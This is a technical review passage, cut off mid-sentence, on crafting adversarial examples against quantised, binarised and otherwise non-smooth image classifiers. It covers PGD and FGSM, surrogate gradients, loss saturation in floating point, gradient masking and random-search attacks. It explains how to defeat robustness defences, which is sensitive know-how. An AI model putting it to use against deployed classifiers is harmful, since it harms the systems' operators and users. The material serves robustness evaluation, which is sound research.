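# Attacking non-smooth and quantised neural networks: random search, backtracking and gradient methods

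## Quantised networks and gradient attacks: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person, but a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Researchers usually make such inputs using the gradient of the network's loss, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss.

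Quantised networks store their numbers in few bits so that they fit on phones and microcontrollers. The rounding can make the gradient zero or misleading, and gradient attacks on these networks often fail. Some researchers conclude that the rounding protects the network. Others argue that adversarial inputs still exist and that the attacker needs a better method, perhaps a repaired gradient, a step size that shrinks after a bad move, or a search that uses only the network's outputs.

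### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier $g$ gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let $x$ be an image of class $c$ that the network classifies correctly. The attacker may replace $x$ with any valid image $z$ in an allowed region, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines as everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The usual distance for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, which makes the region a small cube around $x$, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is $\epsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8, independently of the others.

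The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(z) = g_c(z) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(z)$$

The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. All the points of the allowed region where that happens make up the adversarial set, which may be empty and may consist of separate pieces. To find a member of it, the attacker picks a loss $L$ that grows as the network does worse and solves

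$$\max_z \; L(g(z), c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \;\; z \in [0,1]^d$$

$L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The negated margin also works. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts this maximisation inside a larger problem, in which the weights are trained to minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach. An attack is an attempt to solve the inner maximisation, and it may come close to the maximum or fall well short of it.

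The cheapest attempt takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that the gradient indicates:

$$z = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(g(x), c))$$

Their argument for it starts from a linear score $w \cdot x$. The most damaging change within the bound shifts each input by $\epsilon$ with the sign of its weight, which moves the score by $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01, a change of 8/255 per value moves the score by about 0.96, while the same change with random signs would typically move it by about 0.02. When a network is close to linear, its gradient gives an attacker roughly this advantage over random signs.

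Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and returns to the allowed region each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(g(x^t), c))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel that has moved too far from its original value. Because the formula uses only the gradient's sign, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, and a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move.

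Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8 and a step of 2 on CIFAR-10. With these settings, four steps in the same direction move a pixel to the edge of the region, and clipping undoes any further ones. A much larger step makes pixels jump from edge to edge and skip the values between, while a much smaller one may leave the run close to where it began. More steps let the attacker correct the direction as the gradient changes. A random restart begins the run again from another random point in the region, and the attacker keeps any success. Mądry and colleagues also attacked a network trained to resist attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start, 91.8% with 100 steps from one start, 90.4% with 40 steps from 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts.

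PGD's reputation rests largely on another experiment in the same work. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated points with a far higher loss that gradient methods would not find. Their networks computed in ordinary precision, so the similarity in losses may not carry over to quantised networks.

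### What rounding does to the gradient

Quantisation replaces a number with the nearest of a few permitted values. The practical motive is memory: Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, cite a typical microcontroller with at most 2 megabytes of storage, and a million weights at 32 bits each already take 4. For a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and a precision of $n$ bits, one rule that they use is

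$$Q(x, n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}((2^n - 1)\,x)}{2^n - 1}$$

With two bits, the permitted values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The input is multiplied by 3, rounded to the nearest integer and divided by 3, so 0.40 becomes 1.2, then 1, then 1/3. Raising the input to 0.49 leaves the output at 1/3, but raising it another 0.02, to 0.51, changes the output to 2/3. With eight bits, the function has 255 steps, each so small that the curve looks almost smooth.

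Quantiser conventions vary slightly. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) uses a range symmetric about zero with $2^b - 1$ levels, so its two-bit quantiser has three values, whereas the rule above gives four. Under either convention, the quantiser is a sum of step functions, so its derivative is zero between the jumps and undefined at them.

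Whether this troubles an attacker depends on what the designer rounds. Consider a unit with two inputs and the weights +1 and -1, followed by the usual rectifier, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output is $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. The weights could hardly be coarser, and yet wherever $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ the output rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$ at a steady rate. A network that rounds only its weights is still piecewise differentiable in its input. (That the slope exists does not make it large enough to use, and gradient masking, where a network looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, can occur here too.)

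Now let the same unit output +1 when $x_1 - x_2$ is positive and -1 otherwise. Differences of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same output, and the slope is zero at both. When every path from the input to the output passes through such a rounding, the network is piecewise constant in its input. On each region of constant output, or plateau, the true gradient is zero and so gives no direction to the nearest edge. A full-precision last layer does not change this, because the values that reach it are also constant there.

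Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights, and in many designs activations, that are only +1 or -1. Spiking networks have a similar threshold, but each unit accumulates input over time and sends an all-or-nothing pulse once the total is high enough. Other networks keep only the largest few activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. Gradients still pass through the remaining units, but the output can jump when two units swap ranks at the cut-off.

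### Training through the steps

A flat function makes a network harder to train as well as harder to attack. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that this difficulty once led the field to move from hard thresholds to smooth units. They compared several remedies, including one they named the straight-through estimator. With this method, the network rounds as usual on the forward pass. On the backward pass, where training computes derivatives, the program ignores the rounding and copies the derivative across.

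In BinaryConnect, a method for training networks with binary weights that Bernhard and colleagues describe, the program keeps a full-precision copy $w$ of each weight and uses only its sign $w_b$ in the forward pass. For the training cost $C$ it then takes

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial C}{\partial w_b} \quad \text{if } |w| \le 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the stored weight is 0.3, the derivative with respect to the binary weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first update lowers the stored weight to 0.25, but the network behaves as before. If the derivative stays the same, the seventh update brings the stored weight to -0.05, and the binary weight flips from +1 to -1. BinaryNet also binarises activations and applies the same rule to them.

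*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name has two meanings in the literature. It can mean crudely replacing the missing derivative with a constant, or it can mean an estimator that its proponents derive from a probabilistic model of units that fire at random. Ichikawa and colleagues mean the crude version, which is also the simplest surrogate gradient, a made-up derivative used where the real one is zero or undefined.

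The straight-through estimator works well enough that Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, calls such estimators the backbone of training for quantised networks. Ying also stresses that the estimator is generally not the gradient of the network's actual loss. In one narrow case, a sufficiently wide two-layer network with binary activations that starts from zero weights, Ying proves that the updates follow the gradient of a different, convex loss. Earlier analyses that Ying reviews found that a suitable surrogate points in broadly the right direction when the data are Gaussian, and that the plain identity version can be unstable near some minima.

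An attacker who holds the network can extend the same backward pass to the input, which gives a surrogate gradient even where the true one is zero. The attack needs the surrogate only for the activations, because the weights no longer change. Bernhard and colleagues tested FGSM on CIFAR-10 and found that it reduced the accuracy of their full-precision network from 89% to 12%. With two-bit weights and activations, accuracy fell from 87% to 19%, whereas a true gradient of zero would have left every pixel unchanged. When both weights and activations were binary, accuracy fell only from 79% to 66%, but a network with binary weights alone fell to 11%. The surrogate was thus a fair guide for two-bit activations and a much poorer one for binary activations. People chose it because it lets weights learn, so nothing in its design ensures that it works well for finding adversarial examples.

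### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes full, or white-box, access, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute any derivative, true or surrogate. With weaker access, the attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. Some systems return the scores or probabilities of all classes, so the attacker can tell after each query whether the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. Others return only the final label, which reveals the sign of the margin but not whether a change has brought the input closer to the decision boundary.

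The three kinds of access are not always distinct in practice. Bernhard and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the published full-precision network but not how the manufacturer compressed it for a particular device. The attacker can craft an input using the full-precision version and hope that it also fools the compressed one. Quantised activations also make scores less informative, because all queries on the same plateau return the same scores.

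### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attacker finds adversarial examples for 500 of those, its robust accuracy is 40%. Anyone can check the 500 successes by running the network on the altered images. The attack's failure on the other 400 doesn't prove that they have no adversarial examples, since a better attack might find some. The true robust accuracy, the share of images whose adversarial set is empty, can therefore be lower than the measured figure but not higher.

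Defences are often much less robust than first reported. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed combination of three gradient-based attacks and one random search, on 49 published models with no random component. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes this leaderboard as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

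Occasionally a proof also provides a lower bound on robust accuracy. One MNIST model in the same comparison still classified 93.96% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and the model's developers had verified a lower bound of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points.

Most binarised networks have no such proof, and their measured accuracy under attack can depend heavily on how much effort goes into the attack. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attacked two versions of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 20 PGD steps of size 2 and a bound of 8. The full-precision version's accuracy fell to 0.04% with a single random start. The version with binary weights and activations kept 78.01% accuracy with one start and 59.26% with twenty. Repeating the same attack from more starting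 points lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, which is a strong reason to doubt that 59.26% is close to the true figure.

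## Why fixed-step gradient attacks fail

The extra random starts on the binarised VGG-16 found adversarial examples that a single PGD run had missed. PGD can miss them for at least four reasons. The derivative may be zero almost everywhere. The loss may saturate, so that the chain rule multiplies a usable derivative by zero. The gradient may be correct only within a region smaller than the attack's step. The adversarial set may also consist of separate regions, none of which gradient steps can reach from the starting point. Papers often call all of these gradient masking, although a fix for one may not help with another.

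### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an attacker can change a single number by an amount $d$ between -8 and 8, and that the network's margin depends on $d$ as follows:

| Change $d$ | Margin |
|---|---|
| from -8 to -7 | 3 |
| between -7 and -6 | -1 |
| from -6 up to 1 | 3 |
| from 1 to 2.25 | 2 |
| between 2.25 and 2.75 | -1 |
| from 2.75 to 3 | 2 |
| above 3, up to 8 | 4 |

The adversarial set has two pockets, a left one of width 1 and a right one of width 0.5. The margin is flat between its jumps, so the attacker uses a surrogate gradient, which here points to the right at every $d$. That is the correct direction from 0, because the margin drops to 2 and then to -1. But with steps of 2, PGD visits 2, 4, 6 and 8 and misses the right pocket. The projection undoes any further steps, and the run never goes near the left pocket.

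An attacker who tracks the margin would see it fall to 2 at $d = 2$ and rise to 4 at $d = 4$. The attacker could then return to $d = 2$, the best point so far, and halve the step to reach $d = 3$, where the margin is still 2. Returning to $d = 2$ and halving the step again would reach $d = 2.5$, which is inside the pocket.

A fixed step of 0.5 would also have reached 2.5, but an attacker doesn't know the width of the pockets in advance. Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and that PGD never checks whether the loss is still improving. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with very small steps, which gave no better final results.

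Other methods find the pockets without the surrogate. A uniform random draw from the allowed range lands in a pocket with probability 1.5/16, so finding one takes 10.7 draws on average. The attacker can also estimate a slope by comparing the margin at two points on either side of 0. The margin is 3 at both -0.5 and 0.5, so the estimated slope between them is zero. The margin is 3 at -1.5 and 2 at 1.5, so the estimated slope is negative and the attacker correctly moves right.

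Random restarts help PGD too. With steps of 2, a quarter of all starting points lead into a pocket during the run, so PGD needs four runs on average to find one. This holds only if the attack checks every point it visits. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point of the run, even when an earlier one had fooled the network. In the example, every run that goes on long enough ends at 8 with a margin of 4, so an attack that returns only the last point would fail from every starting point.

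### A derivative that is zero almost everywhere

When a network rounds all its activations, its output has flat stretches like those in the table. PGD using the true derivative then stays at its starting point, whatever the step size, number of steps or bound, so each random restart tests only one random point.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, describes the zero derivative of rounding as gradient masking and calls the resulting robustness a false sense of security. It lists three ways around it: averaging the gradient over random transformations of the input, attacks that use only outputs, and examples made on a full-precision copy. Averaging alone does not solve the problem of a zero derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used it against randomised defences, where any single gradient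 is a noisy sample. On a deterministic network made of flat steps, every sample is zero, so the average is also zero unless the attacker replaces the derivative.

Most attackers replace the true derivative, often without deciding to, because the code that trained the network already contains a straight-through estimator. Any failure then comes from a misleading surrogate or from one of the other causes. Gupta and Ajanthan argue that attacks on binarised networks must fail because of vanishing or exploding gradients, since these networks can train from scratch and contain no randomness. The argument is sound for networks with binary weights alone, because the output still has a slope with respect to the input. With binary activations, successful training shows only that the surrogate gives useful gradients for the weights, not for the input. The near-perfect success rate they report for temperature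 scaling, which multiplies all the scores by one constant, still gives their conclusion some support.

A formula that they use separates a zero derivative from a saturated loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a product,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \psi \, J$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every score with respect to every input value, and $\psi$, the error signal, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. Rounded activations make $J$ zero. Saturation leaves $J$ alone and makes $\psi$ zero.

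### A saturated loss

Take a true class with score $z_c$ and one rival with score $z_r$, and write $\Delta = z_c - z_r$ for the gap, which here is the margin. The cross-entropy loss first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad p_r = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

For two classes, the gradient formula that Croce and Hein give reduces to

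$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_c)\,\nabla_x z_c + p_r\,\nabla_x z_r$$

In exact arithmetic $1 - p_c$ equals $p_r$, so the gradient is $p_r$ times $\nabla_x (z_r - z_c)$. It points in the direction that closes the gap fastest, and only its length shrinks as the gap grows. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so even a factor of $10^{-30}$ would not affect its steps if the computer kept both terms.

In 32-bit floating point, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, so adding $2^{-24}$ or less to 1 gives 1 again. The denominator $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ therefore becomes exactly 1 once the gap $\Delta$ reaches $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6. The computed value of $1 - p_c$ is then zero, and the true class contributes nothing to the gradient.

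The rival's term remains nonzero because floating-point numbers lie much closer together near zero than near 1. At a gap of 17, $p_r$ is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, which floating point can easily represent. The attack still changes the input, but only to raise the rival's score, ignoring the effect on the true class's score. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the rival's score by 1 and the true class's score by 2. Darkening the pixel would narrow the gap, but the truncated gradient is positive, so the attack brightens it.

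The smallest positive 32-bit number is $2^{-149}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything below half of it rounds to zero. $p_r$ rounds to zero when $\Delta$ exceeds $150 \ln 2$, about 104, which makes the whole gradient zero and stops PGD. Some systems replace numbers below $2^{-126}$ with zero to save time, which lowers this limit on $\Delta$ to about 87. The two thresholds, 17 and 104, fall to about 8 and 17 in 16-bit arithmetic and rise to about 37 and 745 in 64-bit arithmetic.

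Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes none of the network's decisions, but it can push the gap past these limits. If the scores in the one-dimensional example were 40 times larger, the pockets would stay where they are and the margin at 0 would be 120. An attacker using cross-entropy would then never leave 0, however good the surrogate gradient. Binarised networks can easily produce gaps this large. A last layer that adds 512 inputs of +1 or -1, with weights of +1 or -1, gives scores from -512 to 512 unless the designer rescales them.

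Researchers first met the problem in defensive distillation, a training method meant as a defence that, as a side effect, made the inputs to the softmax very large. Standard attacks failed on the resulting networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the softmax inputs during the attack and made two other small changes. On MNIST, they could then make the networks classify 96.4% of images as a class of their choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

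Ordinary training can have the same effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies undefended classifiers that sort the bubbles on ballot papers into marked and unmarked. One image with a score gap of 97.8 gave a gradient of exactly zero, while a similar image with a gap of 36.6 did not. A gap of 97.8 lies between the limits of 87 and 104, so the software had probably replaced very small numbers with zero. On a 20-layer ResNet, all 1,000 test bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD, whereas none did on a linear classifier.

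In the same experiments, an attack that adapts its step size also failed when it used cross-entropy loss. On a ResNet trained on ambiguous marks as well as clear bubbles, it left 64.4% accuracy at a bound of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the entire image. When the loss was instead the difference between the two scores, accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255. On the ResNet trained only on clear bubbles, the cross-entropy gradient was useless, and accuracy stayed at 100% at every bound. But that network was also hard to fool with small changes, since the score-difference loss still left 100% accuracy at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255.

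It is less clear how often saturation matters on ordinary benchmarks. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses on published defences. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.07% with a score-difference loss, close to the 39.77% that AutoAttack leaves. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks with the usual bound, replacing cross-entropy with their own rescaled version lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. They attribute these improvements to smaller floating-point errors. But rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each rival class, so these modest gains could have occurred in exact arithmetic too. The 39-point drop on the first network is much harder to explain without saturation.

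### A gradient that holds only nearby

A fixed-step attack can fail even when the derivative exists, the loss doesn't saturate and the computer evaluates both correctly, because the gradient may apply only to a region smaller than the step. A network of ordinary rectifiers is linear as long as the same units stay active, so the gradient is exact within that region. Once a step crosses into the next region, different units are active and the slope can differ.

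*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) bases an attack on this structure. Within a single linear region, an optimisation solver can efficiently find the smallest adversarial change. The attack does this in one region and then picks another at random, because the solution in one region does not reliably indicate which to try next. The paper concludes from its results that established attacks had overestimated robustness.

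How much this harms the attack depends on the size of the regions relative to the step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the regions are very small under k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. A gradient computed in such a region can be exact but useless a short distance away.

Similarly, the surrogate's slope in the one-dimensional example gives the right direction at 0 but the wrong one at 4, where the nearest lower margin is to the left. Halving the step fixed the attack because the direction was right all the way to the pocket. If the direction changed many times between 0 and 2.25, shorter steps would follow each local slope more accurately but get no closer to the pocket. The attacker would then need to measure the slope over a longer distance or use a method that doesn't rely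 on slopes. In practice, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, an attack that uses only scores or labels sometimes optimises a loss better than a gradient attack, even when the attacker knows all the weights.

### An adversarial set in separate pieces

If the margin in the right pocket of the example is raised to 2, an adversarial change still exists between -7 and -6, but the surrogate leads away from it from anywhere further right. An attack that starts at 0 cannot find it with any step size, even if it backtracks and halves the step. Measuring the nearby slope perfectly would not help either, because the margin falls to the right of 0, from 3 to 2. With steps shorter than 1, only runs that start between -8 and -6 succeed, which is an eighth of the range.

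*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) states that PGD succeeds if and only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, which is the set of points from which the attack ends up there. The basin depends on the attack as well as the network. When both pockets are present, PGD with steps of 2 reaches one of them from a quarter of the range. Steps shorter than 0.5 cannot jump over either pocket, and they succeed from about two thirds of the range. The starting point 0 is in a basin for the shorter steps but not for steps of 2.

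A class region can be connected as a whole and still form separate pieces inside the small cube around an image, where the attacker has to stay. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, networks whose layers are no wider than the input have connected decision regions, meaning that between any two inputs with the same label there is a path along which the label never changes. But for two inputs in the cube, every such path may run outside it, where the attack cannot follow.

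More starting points help as long as the basins are fairly large, but chance soon runs out in high dimensions. Suppose that ten numbers must each land in pockets like those of the original example before the network errs. A uniform draw then succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-11}$$

which means about 19 billion draws on average, and an image has far more than ten numbers. If the margin improved each time one number landed in a pocket, the attacker could fix the numbers one at a time and finish in about 107 draws. A random search is thus practical or hopeless depending on whether the outputs reveal partial progress.

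### The signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows necessarily from a defence's design. They sort it into three kinds: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong; stochastic gradients, which vary at random; and vanishing or exploding gradients. Shattered gradients can come from non-differentiable operations, numerical instability, or smooth networks where following the gradient doesn't lead to the highest loss, so this kind could cover all the causes above. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

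They also listed symptoms of masking and warned that the list may not cover every case. Defence papers such as *MPD-SGR* (2025), on spiking networks, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still go through the list to argue that their robustness is real. Some of the symptoms are much better evidence of masking than others.

The best evidence of gradient masking is an attack that succeeds more often than PGD despite having less access to the network. If a network resists PGD but is fooled by examples transferred from another network or found from outputs alone, then PGD missed those examples. Gupta and Ajanthan found that PGD examples made on a full-precision network fooled its binarised counterpart more often than PGD examples made on the binarised network itself. Any of the four causes can produce this result, because the other attack follows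 different directions and reaches different points, so the result doesn't identify which cause is at work.

If the weaker attack does worse than the white-box attack, that is only weak evidence against gradient masking. Transferred examples work only if the two networks share weaknesses, and an output-only attack gets the same score every time if its proposed steps are shorter than the plateaus. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that transferred examples had almost no effect on a spiking object detector, while white-box attacks had a strong effect, and treats this as inconsistent with masking. The result shows that the white-box gradients carried information, but whether they led to the worst inputs remains open, particularly because the paper leaves query-based attacks to future work.

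Another way to check an attack is to enlarge the allowed region. True robust accuracy cannot rise, because the larger region contains the smaller one, and with no limit it must reach zero, because the attacker can substitute a picture of something else. Under the cross-entropy attack, one of the ballot networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had 0% accuracy at a bound of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. This check exposes a saturated loss or a zero derivative, provided that the attack starts from the original image.

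A random start can hide both. As the region grows, the starting noise grows with it and begins to fool the network on its own, so the curve falls as it should. Gupta and Ajanthan saw a normal curve on binarised networks that showed two other signs of masking, and they attributed this to the random start. The check also misses separate pieces almost entirely, because pockets that are tiny at the bound of interest usually belong to much larger areas a little further out, where PGD finds them easily. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* found that PGD succeeds less often on images whose smallest adversarial change is closer to the bound. A slightly larger region would make PGD succeed on those images.

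The effect of adding steps is harder to interpret. Extra steps did not improve Gupta and Ajanthan's attack, which they count as a sign of masking. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra steps and restarts lowered accuracy only slightly, and concludes from this that there was no masking. All four causes flatten the curve, as in the one-dimensional example, where nothing changes after the fourth step, but the curve also flattens when an attack has already found every adversarial example it could find. A flat curve therefore rules out only the possibility that the attack stopped too early. Restarts are more informative when they help, as on the binarised VGG-16, because the outcome then depends on the starting point. That best fits separate pieces and short-range gradients, though a zero derivative would also make each restart a new random draw.

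If a single large step (FGSM) does better than many small ones (PGD), PGD has probably become stuck, which suggests that the gradient is accurate only close to the point where it was computed. This comparison can't detect a zero derivative or a fully saturated loss, because neither attack moves in those cases. *MPD-SGR* applies the test to its two surrogate gradients and finds PGD stronger than FGSM throughout. This suggests that the surrogates are of some use, but PGD could beat FGSM and still miss most of a fragmented adversarial set.

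Athalye and colleagues also suggest testing $10^5$ or more random points. If this finds an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack has failed, whatever the cause. Finding nothing means little in high dimensions. In the ten-number case above, 100,000 draws would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of finding an adversarial example.

*DRIFT* (2025) adds a direct test of the gradient on a defended image classifier. It measures the gradient's length, which would expose a zero derivative or complete saturation. It also compares the slope the gradient predicts with the measured change in the loss a short distance either way along ten random directions per image. The mismatch was small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. But the largest distance tested was 0.01 for the whole image, which changes each colour value by roughly 0.00003 at the usual input size of 224 by 224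 pixels. A PGD step of 2/255 is about 300 times longer. The test therefore shows that the gradient is accurate very close to the image, but a gradient that stops being accurate within one PGD step could still pass.

An alternative is to accept the masking and design the evaluation around it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes a partly discrete network that uses a straight-through estimator, and acknowledges that the network's gradients are obfuscated. The evaluation tests the network with adversarial examples made on smoother substitute models and with Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. It reports the lowest accuracy across these attacks.

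## The case that discontinuity protects a network

Some researchers see discontinuity as a defence worth designing into a network. They argue that a network whose output jumps gives a gradient attack no reliable direction, and that a network that rounds its internal values may absorb a small change before it reaches the output. The first effect makes members of the adversarial set harder to find without removing any, while the second would shrink the set.

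### Binarised networks with random weights

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed that very low precision makes networks resistant to some attacks, as well as saving memory and time. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too close to linear. Binarised networks seemed more non-linear and discontinuous than ordinary ones, and their coarse weights also limit how closely they can fit the training data. Galloway and colleagues also suspected that whatever makes these networks hard to train would make them hard to attack in small steps.

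A toy experiment gave some support to the idea that discontinuity protects a network. It compared two tiny networks trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, one with a binarised hidden layer and one without. Both learned a reasonable decision boundary, but the binarised network's derivative with respect to its input had sharp edges and peaks. When the number of hidden units was doubled, the derivative lost nearly all its structure, and an attacker following it would soon have done no better than by guessing.

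They also tried making some weights random. On every pass, even after training, the network draws each binary weight $w_b$ in one layer afresh, with a probability that depends on the stored full-precision value $w$:

$$P(w_b = +1) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{w + 1}{2}\right)\right)$$

A stored weight of 0.3 becomes +1 on 65% of passes and -1 on the rest. A 100-step attack therefore faces 100 slightly different networks, and a perturbation direction that works against one may not work against the next.

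Most of the tests used MNIST. Galloway and colleagues compared a full-precision network, a plain binary one, and a binary one with a small learned scaling factor in its hidden layers. They attacked each with FGSM, once with the network's own gradient and once with the gradient of a substitute, a small smooth network trained on labels obtained by querying the target. The table gives the accuracy of the largest networks at a perturbation bound of 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

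| Network | FGSM with its own gradient | FGSM from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network's high apparent robustness in the first column seems to come from gradient masking. The best evidence is that an attacker who had never seen its weights fooled it on many more images than one who had. The network's advantage also vanished once it had a scaling factor. Galloway and colleagues identified saturation as the cause. In a smaller plain binary network, they found scores about four times as large as in the other two kinds of network, and they compared the effect to defensive distillation. They believed that a second kind of masking, caused by discontinuous gradients, would be harder to overcome.

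For that second kind of evidence, they used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a given wrong class. After 100 iterations, the best full-precision network kept 1.8% accuracy, the plain binary networks kept between 7% and 22%, depending on their size, and the network with random weights kept 71%. The paper's conclusion compares this 71% with the 1.8%, but the random network's accuracy was still falling. After 1,000 iterations it was down to 38% and the plain binary network was at 19%, while the full-precision networks had reached zero much earlier.

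Even the 38% is weak evidence about the adversarial set. The attack is designed to keep the change small but has no fixed limit on it. An attack without a limit should always succeed eventually, so any remaining accuracy measures how often the attack failed.

The attack also used the gradient from a single random draw at each step, whereas attackers normally average over several draws against randomised defences. When Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step on three networks with other randomised defences, their combination of attacks left each network with lower accuracy than its original paper had reported, and two of them were more than 20 points lower. Galloway and colleagues' random network might do better than those defences, but an attack without averaging can't show whether it does.

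Galloway and colleagues' most encouraging result for binarised networks doesn't depend on discontinuity. When they trained with PGD examples, the largest scaled binary network kept 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at a bound of 0.3, against 85% for the full-precision network of the same size. With a quarter as many filters, the binary network fell behind, at 67% against 80%. Both large networks stayed above 96% under the substitute attack. The network with random weights had the same kind of training but kept only about 78% under that attack. Galloway and colleagues concluded that PGD training worked better than randomness because it improves the decision boundary instead of confusing the attacker.

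### Dense jumps by design

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made discontinuity the whole defence. Other work had suggested that accurate classifiers may always have adversarial examples, so they aimed for a network in which these are "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced the rectifier in every layer with a function that compares all the outputs $y$ of the layer and keeps the $k$ largest:

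$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed share $\gamma$ of the layer's outputs, in most of their tests 10% or 20%.

Suppose a layer has three outputs, 5, 3.01 and 3.00, and keeps only the two largest. A unit in the next layer weights the three by 1, 2 and -2, so it receives $5 + 6.02 = 11.02$. If a tiny change to the image makes the last two outputs swap values, the unit receives $5 - 6.02 = -1.02$. An ordinary rectifier would pass all three outputs, and the same change would move the sum only from 5.02 to 4.98. The swap takes only a tiny change because the two outputs are nearly equal, and the jump is large because their weights in the next layer are quite different.

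Xiao and colleagues supported the design with two theorems. One concerns a layer of width $l$ with random weights, which takes an input $x$ of $m$ numbers. If

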